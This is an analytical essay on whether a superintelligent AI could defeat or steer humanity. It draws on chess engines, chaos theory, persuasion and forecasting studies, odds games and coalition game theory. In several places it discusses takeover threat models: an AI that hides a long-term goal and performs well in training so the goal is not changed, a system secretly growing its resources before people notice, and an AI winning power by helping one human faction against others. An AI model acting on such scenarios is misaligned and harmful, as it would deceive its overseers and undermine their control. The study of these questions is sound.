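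An AI system could partly make up for slow feedback by running many copies. If developers can find a way to combine what the copies learn, a thousand copies that each spend a year in a different company will collect a thousand years of experience, but none of them will have seen what happens in the second year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, gave only a 40% chance that anyone would find a way by 2043 for general AI systems to learn faster than humans, because many skills depend on feedback that arrives one step at a time.

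### The case against "3-dimensional chess"

In their essay, Barak and Edelman accept that AI systems may become far better than people in many fields, but they doubt that such a system would defeat humanity with long-term strategies too complicated for people to follow, which they call "3-dimensional chess". Their argument depends on the horizon of a task, meaning how far ahead someone must plan or judge the consequences of an action. They count winning a chess game and designing a bridge as short-term goals, and managing a company for a decade and taking over the world as long-term ones.

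On these definitions, chess engines' victories are evidence about short-horizon skill. People could use AI with that kind of skill to defend themselves, so Barak and Edelman say the relevant contest is between a long-horizon AI and people helped by short-horizon AI. They argue that people would lose control only if systems with long-term goals were much more powerful than short-horizon ones in several key fields.

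Their first premise is that the returns to intelligence shrink as the time horizon lengthens. A detailed simulation of the atmosphere predicts tomorrow's weather better than a simple forecast does, but for a day next month, nobody does much better than the average for the time of year, which anyone can look up. They support the premise with data from Dal Bó and colleagues on how Swedish men in various occupations had scored on the army's cognitive test.

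| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
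| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |

The politicians and chief executives make decisions that have longer horizons or involve more people. They earn more than the doctors, lawyers and economists but scored lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

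The table can't show how much better a chief executive would do with a higher score. Companies and voters choose leaders for several qualities at once, and few people have both an exceptional score and exceptional charisma. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) points out that a trade-off between intelligence and a quality such as charisma would explain the figures just as well. An AI system might not face that trade-off. The table also compares people only with other people, so it is weak evidence about a system far outside the human range. Among the chief executives, those who ran larger firms had higher scores. That could mean intelligence matters more when a decision affects more people, or only that large firms can be choosier.

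The division of jobs is questionable too. One reader of the essay replied that scientists often work on very long programmes, such as the one Richard Hamilton began and Grigori Perelman finished by proving the Poincaré conjecture. The reader thought many companies mainly try to do well next quarter, and many politicians to win the next election.

Barak and Edelman's second premise is that AI does best at work that people can judge on its own merits. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it. Physicists took centuries to develop quantum mechanics, but undergraduates now learn it in a few terms. A queen sacrifice in chess may be harder to check, because its only full explanation could be an enormous tree of moves and replies.

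Barak and Edelman bring the premises together by imagining two firms. The first has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. If an adviser recommends selling a product at a loss to increase market share, the chief executive can understand the reasoning and see whether market share goes up. AI runs the whole of the second firm. Its strategy has no short explanation and pays off only if followed to the end, so the owners have to trust it blindly. They think the second firm would have little advantage, if any, and that a sensible board wouldn't take the risk.

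Chess gives some reason to doubt this. As Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote, teams of a human and an engine used to beat engines playing alone, but major tournaments for such teams seem to have died out once engines became so strong that the human added nothing. They would say that a company isn't like a chess game. That is true, but then the case for the first firm depends on how unpredictable business is, and chess doesn't support it. The first firm also has to choose what its AI advisers should aim for. For example, OpenAI could measure users' approval of GPT-4o from day to day, but using that measure helped produce a worse assistant.

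In the thought experiment, most people end up in the same position either way. If the first firm wins, a human chief executive is in charge, and everyone else has no more say than before.

### Long-term goals from short-term training

Barak and Edelman also argue that systems trained on short tasks are unlikely to acquire long-term goals. Their example is text prediction. Once a passage has repeated the word "blah" ten times, the next word is very easy to predict. A language model with the goal of maximizing its total score over a long passage might therefore accept a few bad predictions at the start and then write "blah" forever. GPT-3, the OpenAI model they discuss, didn't do this. It had learned to do well at each prediction separately.

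*AI will change the world but won't take it over*, a discussion of the essay on another site, includes the reply that a system that happens to acquire a long-term goal during training has a reason to perform well on every short task, because poor performance would lead the training algorithm to change that goal. A wide range of long-term goals would therefore produce the same good results as the intended short-term one. This shows that such a goal could survive training once it existed, but not how often one would arise. Barak and Edelman's "blah" example is some evidence that ordinary text prediction doesn't easily produce one.

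### When better measurement stops helping

Chaos theory gives the premise about horizons a firmer basis than the Swedish scores do. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, an initial error e becomes e × 2ᵗ after t days, and a forecast is useful until the error reaches some limit L. The forecast therefore lasts

t = log₂(L / e) days.

If the error doubles every day, dividing the initial error e by 1,000 extends the forecast by log₂(1,000), or about 10 days. Another thousandfold reduction adds only another 10. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) points out that nobody can remove the error completely, because measuring devices and quantum mechanics both limit precision. It also says that weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about 10 days.

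Foresight reaches its limit much sooner in pinball. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round bumpers. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error the width of an atom is then about as wide as a bumper, and no player, however intelligent, could predict where the ball will go next.

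Human brains may also be partly chaotic. AI Impacts says that in whatever respects they are chaotic, even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would diverge from the original within about a second. That would rule out a machine taking over by saying exactly the right thing to one person, who then speaks in a slightly different tone to another, and so on through a long chain. It wouldn't rule out plans that depend on how people behave on average.

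Adam Elkus's *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from military history. Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for everything that goes wrong when a plan is carried out. Elkus's example is Vladimir Putin, who planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine with a few advisers and relied on reports from people who told him what he wanted to hear. An AI system that had to work through people would depend on their reports too. Elkus argues that stories of an AI takeover leave out the trouble the AI would have with people, but he doesn't claim that this refutes them.

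One good reply to the argument from chaos, made in the short essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, is that the argument would often rule out human planning too. People also live among chaotic systems and still carry out plans. Showing that a superintelligence couldn't do much better would require showing that people have already found nearly all the regularities useful for planning, and scientific progress gives no sign of this.

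An actor can also correct course as it goes. Suppose again that errors double daily, starting at 1 metre, and that a boat runs aground if it is 1,000 metres off course. A captain who sets the rudder once and never adjusts it will run aground within 10 days. If she measures her position every morning and steers back to within 1 metre, she is never more than 2 metres off, and she can continue for years without forecasting more than a day ahead. A commenter in *You can’t predict a game of pinball* makes the general point that the better an actor can control outcomes, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts.

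The captain needs a working rudder, though, and a chance to use it every day. In Chin and colleagues' terms, she needs the whole loop of sensing, deciding and acting. An AI system that can only answer questions may not have that loop, while one that runs a company's accounts and correspondence might. Developers and governments can also correct course if they notice problems soon enough.

A commenter in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, observes that a capable planner would also avoid plans that require impossible predictions. An investor, for example, can decide to save money without knowing next year's share prices. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay argues that an AI system would need to find only one strategy that gives it a decisive advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy.

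In a contest, an actor only needs to outdo its rivals, and two people who are both bad at predicting the future can still differ in skill. A party with a 55% chance of winning each of many independent contests has about an 84% chance of being ahead after 101 of them, and a 99.9% chance after 1,001. This calculation assumes that no single loss is fatal and that the other side doesn't improve. It would also apply to a company whose AI is slightly better than everyone else's.

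Chaos makes it very implausible that an intricate takeover plan could work if it depends on exact long-range prediction. It gives much less protection against an actor that can watch what happens and adjust. AI Impacts similarly treats Barak and Edelman's argument as a reason to expect a smaller gap in skill, but not one close to zero.

### How much room there is above people

Headroom is how far performance at a task can exceed that of the best humans. Noughts and crosses has none, because most people learn to force a draw as children. Planning several bounces ahead in pinball has very little, because neither people nor machines can do it. Chess turned out to have a lot, including the gap between Carlsen's rating and Stockfish's higher one.

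Even in chess, playing better than humans took little that human players wouldn't recognise. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an edited excerpt from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's paper, notes that AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. Researchers who examined its network found quantities that corresponded to human concepts, such as the balance of material. AlphaZero mostly did what strong players do, but more consistently. A commenter replied that this depends on how rich a game is, and that the lesson looks different in Go. If so, extending the series from noughts and crosses to chess, Go and then the world would suggest that a superintelligence could surprise us a good deal.

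Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is misleading because machines beat people there through speed, which they consider irrelevant in most areas. They argue that in many real tasks the best humans are already close to the limit set by unavoidable randomness. They named two such tasks, forecasting geopolitical events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own self-interest, and predicted that AI won't be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at either. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical response, describes both predictions as already false or soon to be.

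### What happened in tests of persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people who had strong incentives to win. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how many points each human group moved opinion, compared with a chat on an unrelated subject, and how much further AI moved it.

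| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their results improved by an amount small enough to be due to chance. No individual in any of the first four groups had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

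The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at roughly the debaters' pace and length. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, this number strongly predicted how far opinions moved.

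This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's general claim that people are close to the limit at persuasion. It also counts against their view that speed seldom matters, since speed and volume seem to account for most of the AI's advantage. Barak and Edelman had also been sceptical, comparing social manipulation to getting a bone from a dog, where being much cleverer than the dog helps little. The AI won these contests without having to predict any particular person's thoughts, so the unpredictability of human brains gave little protection.

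Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction, about persuading people to act against their own interests, remains untested. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Giving away a few pence is a small sacrifice that many people make gladly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to similar tests with a £20 bonus, and they were right that such tests provide little evidence about whether an AI could persuade a guard to open a door.

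The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A campaign that talks to voters in the week before an election doesn't need a lasting effect, but an AI system or a government trying to change a population's views permanently would have to keep talking to people.

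The participants were also poor at noticing false claims, and whether they suspected a persuader of lying had almost no connection with how much of what the persuader said was inaccurate. This favours anyone who can make a large number of claims and doesn't care whether they are true. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the companies that supply the models could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

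### Forecasting tournaments and longer tasks

Forecasting tournaments show that even humans can forecast better than most people do. Sotala describes the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers predicted political events. The best of them, the superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants were about events 100 days away. Philip Tetlock, who led the project, had found in earlier research that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Skill apparently improves forecasts made months ahead, but it may help very little with forecasts made decades ahead.

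AI systems have been catching up with the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives people and language models the same questions about future events. It scores them by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, so lower is better and a constant answer of 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Models had already overtaken the public, and would match superforecasters in late 2026 if the trend continued linearly. *The Guardian* reported in September 2025 that an AI system from the British company Mantic had come eighth in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus.

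Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't forecast meaningfully better than trained people, so a model that only matched those people would not refute them. The prediction would fail if models kept improving at the same rate after that point, while a halt soon afterwards would be good evidence for a low ceiling on forecasting skill. We wouldn't learn much from either outcome about forecasts for 20 years ahead, because tournament organisers need questions with answers they can check fairly soon.

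Barak and Edelman's remarks on reinforcement learning have held up less well. They wrote in 2022 that its success had been very limited outside games and other simple settings. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a version of its R1 model by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a model that could already predict text. Its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Developers now use the method widely for mathematics and programming, but these fields resemble games because software can check the answers and a model can easily try again. The successes fit Barak and Edelman's claim that AI does best at work people can judge on its own merits, but they don't solve the problem of dead ends in long, irreversible projects.

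The length of task that AI can handle has also grown quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR later estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

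These figures are rough. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Most of the tasks involve software and have results that a program can score. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for anything dangerous or expensive. If a model fails at a constant rate over time and completes a 16-hour task half the time, it completes a 5-hour task about 80% of the time, and reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less.

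Under the same assumption, this model would have practically no chance of completing a 2,000-hour project, about a working year, without a fatal mistake. If its horizon doubled every four months, a slower pace than METR estimated in January, it would take about 28 months to reach a 50% chance of completing such a project. The assumption might be too pessimistic for a model that notices and repairs its own mistakes, and too optimistic if rivals are trying to make the model fail.

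Rapid growth in these horizons weakens any argument that AI will be confined to short tasks. It doesn't yet test Barak and Edelman's claim about strategy, because a two-day programming task still ends with something a person can check. A fair test would run many pairs of firms of the kind they describe in real markets for years, since the worse-run firm in any single pair might win by luck.

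## Unequal forces, many players and shared interests

How much a skilled player can achieve depends on her resources. In chess, both sides start with the same sixteen pieces, there is no third player, and the two sides have nothing to gain by cooperating. A superintelligence might start with a few rented computers in a world where people own nearly everything else, compete with one another, and would pay for its work.

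### What an extra piece is worth

Chess players even up a mismatch by giving odds, which means the stronger player starts without some of her pieces. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, used odds to test how big an advantage he needed against Stockfish 14. He puts his rating at about 1100, roughly 2,450 points below the engine's. By the Elo formula, he would score about one point in 1.3 million games from the normal starting position.

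He won nine out of ten games with a queen's advantage and two out of four when Stockfish started without its bishops. With a rook's advantage, he took about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to win. With a knight's advantage, he lost every game.

He protected his pieces and swapped them off whenever he could. On the usual scale, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so with an extra queen he started with 39 points against 30. Swapping all the knights and bishops made it 27 against 18, a proportionally larger advantage, and left Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook helped less than its points suggest because rooks usually stay in the corner until late in the game. By the time he could use it, he had often lost most of his lead.

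Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity facing a superhuman AI to an amateur facing a grandmaster. In reply, titotal argues that an amateur with an extra queen can win. He adds that if people discovered a hostile AI system early, they would have the world's armies on their side, and the system would still depend on them for electricity and servers.

Stockfish is a poor test of this, though. It picks the move that does best against the strongest reply, so it passes up traps that a strong player would avoid, even when an amateur would probably fall into them. *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* is by a player rated 1300 who also beat Stockfish with a queen's advantage, but who suspected that an engine trained to play without a queen would win easily.

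### Engines trained to give odds

The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's published design, have now made versions that specialise in giving odds. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training a network on games against an engine that imitates strong human players. According to Lichess, Leela avoids exchanges even when this worsens its position, and chooses pawn structures that people have little experience of.

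The search had to change too. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) found that longer ordinary searches eventually made Leela worse at playing without a queen. It won 35% of games against a fixed opponent when it searched 800 positions per move, but only 25% at 20,000, because a longer search assumes better replies from the opponent. Joshi's method searches the opponent's replies briefly, then fixes the mix of good and bad replies while the search for Leela's own moves continues. Leela's win rate rose to 58% at 800 positions and 82% at 20,000.

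The table shows how these versions have done against strong humans. The Lenderman result comes from Marcogio9. *Man and machine* (The Spectator, 2025) describes Nakamura's loss with an extra knight, and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports Nakamura's later loss with an extra rook. Kaufman is a grandmaster who helps to run the Leela bots. The last two results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

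| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time per player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 83% of 18 games |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, world number two | A few minutes | 88% of 16 games |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 68% of 14 games |
| Rook | Club players and masters, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 71% of 31 games |
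| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 41% of 34 games |

Masters and grandmasters played over 400 games at that time limit in the queen-for-knight challenge, and only Xiong came out ahead.

People do much better when they have time to think. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that at rook odds, having 90 minutes instead of a few is worth about 600 rating points to a strong player. In early 2025 Joel Benjamin, who had advised IBM on Deep Blue, played a version of Leela at the slower pace with a knight's advantage. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes a report that Benjamin led 4–3 with one game to go, so he couldn't lose the match.

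Casual online games probably make Leela look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who begin to win stop playing or choose a harder setting, while people who keep losing stay interested. One reader, who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess, beat Leela in only about nine attempts when it started without its knights and bishops.

### Why these games give no exchange rate

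It would be useful to know how large an advantage in resources makes up for a given disadvantage in intelligence, but in chess, even the skill gap that a queen makes up for varies. titotal, rated 1100, nearly always beat Stockfish with a queen advantage, whereas the Leela Chess Zero project says that a player needs to be close to International Master strength to break even with Leela in fast games. Time limits explain part of the difference, but much of it comes from how the engine learned to play.

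The value of an extra piece also depends on how skilled the player is. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master, 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to a typical eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway.

Outside chess, it isn't clear how to measure either quantity. A chess player has full control of their pieces, while many different people control the world's soldiers, power stations and factories, and an AI system might persuade or bribe some of those people. As titotal acknowledges, his experiment provides very little information about what would correspond to a queen in a real conflict. He expects secrets, new technology and betrayal to favour the more intelligent side, but points out that the difference in resources could be far larger than any in chess.

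The games do show that skill can't overcome every handicap. They also show that one opponent is an unreliable guide to the handicap needed, since anyone who had tried only Stockfish would have badly underestimated Leela.

Both players in an odds game know about the missing queen before the first move, but people may not notice a conflict with an AI system until much of their advantage is gone. Suppose people have 1,000 times the resources of a system that is secretly working against them, and the system doubles its resources every month. Their advantage falls to about 31 to 1 after five months and 4 to 1 after eight, and it is gone after ten. If they noticed the conflict three months sooner, their advantage at that point would be eight times larger.

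One of titotal's readers objected that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence, which a superintelligence would win. This is a good reason not to rely on early discovery, but it assumes that the system is already extremely good at hiding when it first has something to hide. Less capable systems with similar aims might give themselves away earlier, and a system that doubled its computers every month would find it hard to hide how much electricity they used.

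Odds games also give the extra material to the less skilled player. A government that commanded a superintelligence could have both greater skill and greater resources, including in a conflict with its own public.

### When there are more than two players

A beginner with Stockfish on her phone can beat Magnus Carlsen. This is cheating in chess, but elsewhere people often use AI against each other, and the weaker side may have the better system. A small country with the best AI could beat a larger rival.

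The same reasoning offers some hope against an AI system that nobody commands. titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI that cooperates with people might defeat a much more intelligent one that doesn't. Kaufman's estimates support this, because extra material is worth more to a better player. People with a capable AI adviser should therefore get more out of their resources than they would alone. However, they would have to be right that the adviser was cooperating, and the benefit would go first to whoever commanded the adviser.

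With three or more parties, the strongest may not win. Suppose three parties have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, counting both skill and resources. Any two can defeat the third and take a prize worth 12, which they divide in proportion to their strengths.

| Coalition | Stronger partner's share | Weaker partner's share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| 5 and 3 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 and 3 | 6.9 | 5.1 |

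The two weaker parties do best by allying with each other, which leaves the strongest with nothing. The strongest can still break up this alliance by offering the weakest party half the prize, more than the 5.1 it would otherwise get. A superintelligence might take control in the same way, by helping one human group against its rivals.

Similarly, when fewer than a thousand Spaniards besieged the Aztec capital in Mexico in 1521, tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other local states fought beside them. Those states had their own reasons to want the Aztecs beaten. Tlaxcala kept some privileges afterwards, but under Spanish rule.

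The weakest party can bargain only while its help could change the result. If its strength fell from 3 to ½, the strongest could beat both of the others together and would not need to offer either of them anything. People could likewise lose their bargaining power if AI systems came to hold nearly all the skill and resources. The systems might then bargain among themselves, as great powers have sometimes divided up smaller countries without consulting them.

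The outcome also depends on how many different aims the systems have. A million copies of one system with the same aim might act as a single player, while two systems with conflicting aims might each seek human allies. *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* compares humanity to a team of children playing football against a star player. It asks whether the children are organised and whether he has bribed any of them, and concludes that they lose if he can easily copy himself. This conclusion assumes that all the copies play for the same team.

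### When both sides can gain

Chess is zero-sum, so no deal could make both players better off. The table below shows a general-sum game in which an AI system and a group of people each choose to trade or attack. The first number in each pair is the AI's payoff and the second is the people's.

| | People trade | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI trades | 4, 3 | 0, 2 |
| AI attacks | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

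If both sides expect trade, neither has a reason to attack, because attacking would lower the AI's payoff from 4 to 3 and the people's from 3 to 2. But if either side is sure the other will attack, it does better to attack too. With these numbers, each side should trade as long as it thinks the other is more likely to trade than to attack. Shared interests make peace possible here, but both sides also need some reason to trust each other, such as courts that would punish an attack.

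Trade stops protecting the people when the AI gains more by attacking them while they trade than by trading with them. That could happen if conquest took fewer resources or if, as Yudkowsky's character Tessa feared, machines replaced the people's work. If the 3 in the bottom row rose to 5, the AI would do better by attacking, whatever the people did. The people would then do better by attacking too, and each side would get 1. Peaceful trade would have given the AI 4, so it would have a reason to look for a way to make a promise it couldn't break.

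Even reliable trade doesn't guarantee people a good bargain. They would rather trade than attack as long as trade gives them more than 2 points, so an AI that set the terms could take almost 1 of their 3 points. The AI in the table could also stand for a company that commands AI and bargains with its customers. The table also leaves out everyone who isn't a party to the deal. A company and a government, for example, could both profit from an agreement that made the public worse off.

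### A game in which a human can outscore any AI

In *Political economy of superhuman AI* (2022), the King's College London economist Ismail uses a general-sum game to argue that, under certain assumptions, no AI can be superhuman at everything. The paper calls a general AI superhuman if it meets three conditions: it outperforms a representative human in at least one game, the human doesn't outperform it in any game, and experts don't judge its play to be below average in any game. One player outperforms another by getting a strictly higher expected payoff over a series in which the two swap roles.

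His proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. In a ten-turn version, a player who stops on turn t gets t + 1 points and the other player gets t − 1. Stopping on turn 1 therefore gives the player who stops 2 points and the other 0, while stopping on turn 10 gives them 11 and 9. If nobody stops, the first player gets 12 and the second gets 10.

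On turn 10, the second player gets 11 points by stopping and only 10 by continuing. The first player can foresee this, so they do better to stop on turn 9 and get 10 points rather than 9. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so if both players followed it, the game would end on the first turn with 2 and 0 points, although both could have had at least 9. Ismail reports that people in experiments overwhelmingly continue at their first opportunity when the total grows like this, but mostly stop at once when the total is fixed.

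An AI that always stopped at once would do much worse than ordinary people, so experts would judge it below average. A superhuman AI would therefore have to continue at least sometimes. But Ismail assumes that the human can read the AI's code and work out its strategy, while the AI can't predict hers. She can then stop one turn before it does and finish two points ahead.

The table shows the total points from two games, one in each role, against a human who knows the AI's strategy and maximises her own points. The AI's last turn is turn 9 when it goes first and turn 10 when it goes second.

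| AI's strategy | AI's total | Human's total |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 2 | 2 |
| Stop on its last turn | 15 | 19 |
| Stop on its last turn with probability 60% | 20.2 | 19.4 |

Ismail's argument relies on the case in the second row. He acknowledges that the human needs to know the AI's strategy, since otherwise she has to guess. If she goes first and expects the AI to stop on turn 10, but it stops on turn 8, she gets 7 points and it gets 9. Nobody can read a strategy directly from the billions of numbers in a large neural network. Developers can come closer to the access Ismail assumes by practising against a fixed copy, as researchers did with KataGo, but most people can't. Ismail recommends making research on superhuman AI widely accessible. He also recommends banning AI systems from accessing human brains, because a system that could predict the human's choices might outguess her.

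The third row shows a gap in the argument. Ismail allows the AI to randomise, but claims in his proof that a human who replies as well as possible will still finish ahead unless the AI is very likely to stop at once. That isn't true with these payoffs. Suppose the AI goes first and the game reaches turn 8. The human can stop and beat the AI by 9 points to 7. If she continues, she averages 9.2 and the AI averages 9.6. Ismail assumes she is rational, meaning she maximises her own payoff, so she continues and comes second. She would finish ahead again if she could also see in advance how the AI's random choice would turn out.

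The definition of success matters even when players don't randomise. By Ismail's measure, the AI in the first row does not lose and the AI in the second row does, although the first gets 2 points and the second gets 15. An AI system that wanted resources for its own aims would much prefer the 15. The aim in chess is to finish ahead of the opponent, but in a general-sum game a player may do best for itself by letting another player do even better.

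A system's failure on Ismail's test would also do little to protect people. A system fails if a human can outscore it in just one game, but it might still be able to take over a power grid.

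## An AI system, a small group or the public: who would steer

Chess players have used engines as partners for almost thirty years. Governments and companies are also more likely to take a superintelligence's advice than to compete against it, so it matters how much the human partner still decides.

### Engines as partners

In June 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format Kasparov called advanced chess, in which both men consulted an engine during the games. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier without computers, but the León match ended 3–3. The engines caught both players' tactical mistakes, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

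Between 2005 and 2008, a series of online "freestyle" tournaments admitted any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs won the first, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that these mixed teams, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best humans and the best machines of the time. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan found mixed results in his study *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years, using Stockfish 4, a later and stronger engine, to judge the moves. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choice of move, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the engines'.

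Humans then came to contribute less to centaurs, the teams that pair a human with chess engines. In 2017 an engine won a freestyle tournament outright, and the best centaur came third. Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017) concluded from AlphaZero's results that the human now added "absolutely nothing" to the team. The same blog's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explained that the human's main job had usually been to choose between programs when they disagreed. Engines have since become diverse enough for that choice to matter again, but a program now makes it.

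Shoresh's own experiment suggests that a strong engine can still benefit from a weaker partner. He combined Leela with Maia, a program that imitates human play, and trained a network to recognise which of them had the advantage in a given position. The network did this better than a chess expert. But all three members of the team are programs, so the experiment doesn't show that a person would still be useful.

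*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, separates two claims that people often confuse:

- Augmentation: the team does better than the human alone.
- Synergy: the team does better than the human alone and better than the AI alone.

A beginner who copies Stockfish's moves plays far better than they would alone (augmentation) but no better than Stockfish (no synergy). The review cites a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined experiments from many kinds of work and found that, on average, AI improved people's results but the teams did no better than the better partner alone.

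It is unclear how far this applies outside chess. In *Gwern about centaurs*, avturchin (2018) relayed a prediction by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that no useful human-machine partnership would last more than ten years. A reader objected that nobody can generalise so easily from a game with limited options and full information. Gwern replied that the people who had promoted centaur chess as a model for other work shouldn't have generalised from it either.

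### What correspondence players still decide

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move, and the international federation, the ICCF, allows engines. The table gives the share of draws in recent world championship finals. The first three rows come from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, and the others from Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) and his report for 2026.

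| Final | Games | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| 25th | 120 | 75.0% |
| 30th | 136 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 136 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 136 | 92.6% |
| 34th, to August 2026 | about 57 of 105 | 100% |

Even these figures overstate how often anyone wins. In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 of the 17 games that weren't drawn. In the 33rd, all ten wins came about because a former champion, Alexander Dronov, died during the event. The ten players who won those games drew all their others and now share the title.

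Jon Edwards won the 32nd final with two wins, one of them because of a clerical error. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he describes what was left for him to do. He researched his opponents' past games, chose openings they had handled badly, and looked for slow plans that extended further ahead than engines could search. In one game he spent 37 moves inducing his opponent to advance one pawn. The next stage of the plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed his opponent to claim a draw. He tried something else, and the game ended in a draw.

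Players can also change what they are playing for. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, reports that about 98% of games in many tournaments are now draws, and describes a trial of a new scoring system. Under this system, a win is worth 5 points, and a player who finishes a drawn game with more material gets 3 points to the opponent's 1. Some players decline to enter at all. The organisers of the 34th final wanted 17 players but found only 15 who were qualified and willing.

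### Delegating means and delegating ends

A correspondence chess player who copies every engine move has delegated the means of pursuing a result, but she chose the result herself. Means and ends are easier to separate in chess, where the rules define winning, than in government, where a plan usually settles questions that the goal left open. If a ruler asks for fewer road deaths and her adviser recommends lower speed limits, the recommendation includes a judgement about how much travelling time a life is worth.

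A ruler who has followed every recommendation of an AI adviser for ten years may or may not still be setting the goals. A patient may follow all of her doctor's instructions because they work, but the doctor would give her different ones if she wanted to run marathons instead of living without pain. Similarly, the ruler still sets the goals if she could have asked for a different kind of country and received equally good advice on building it.

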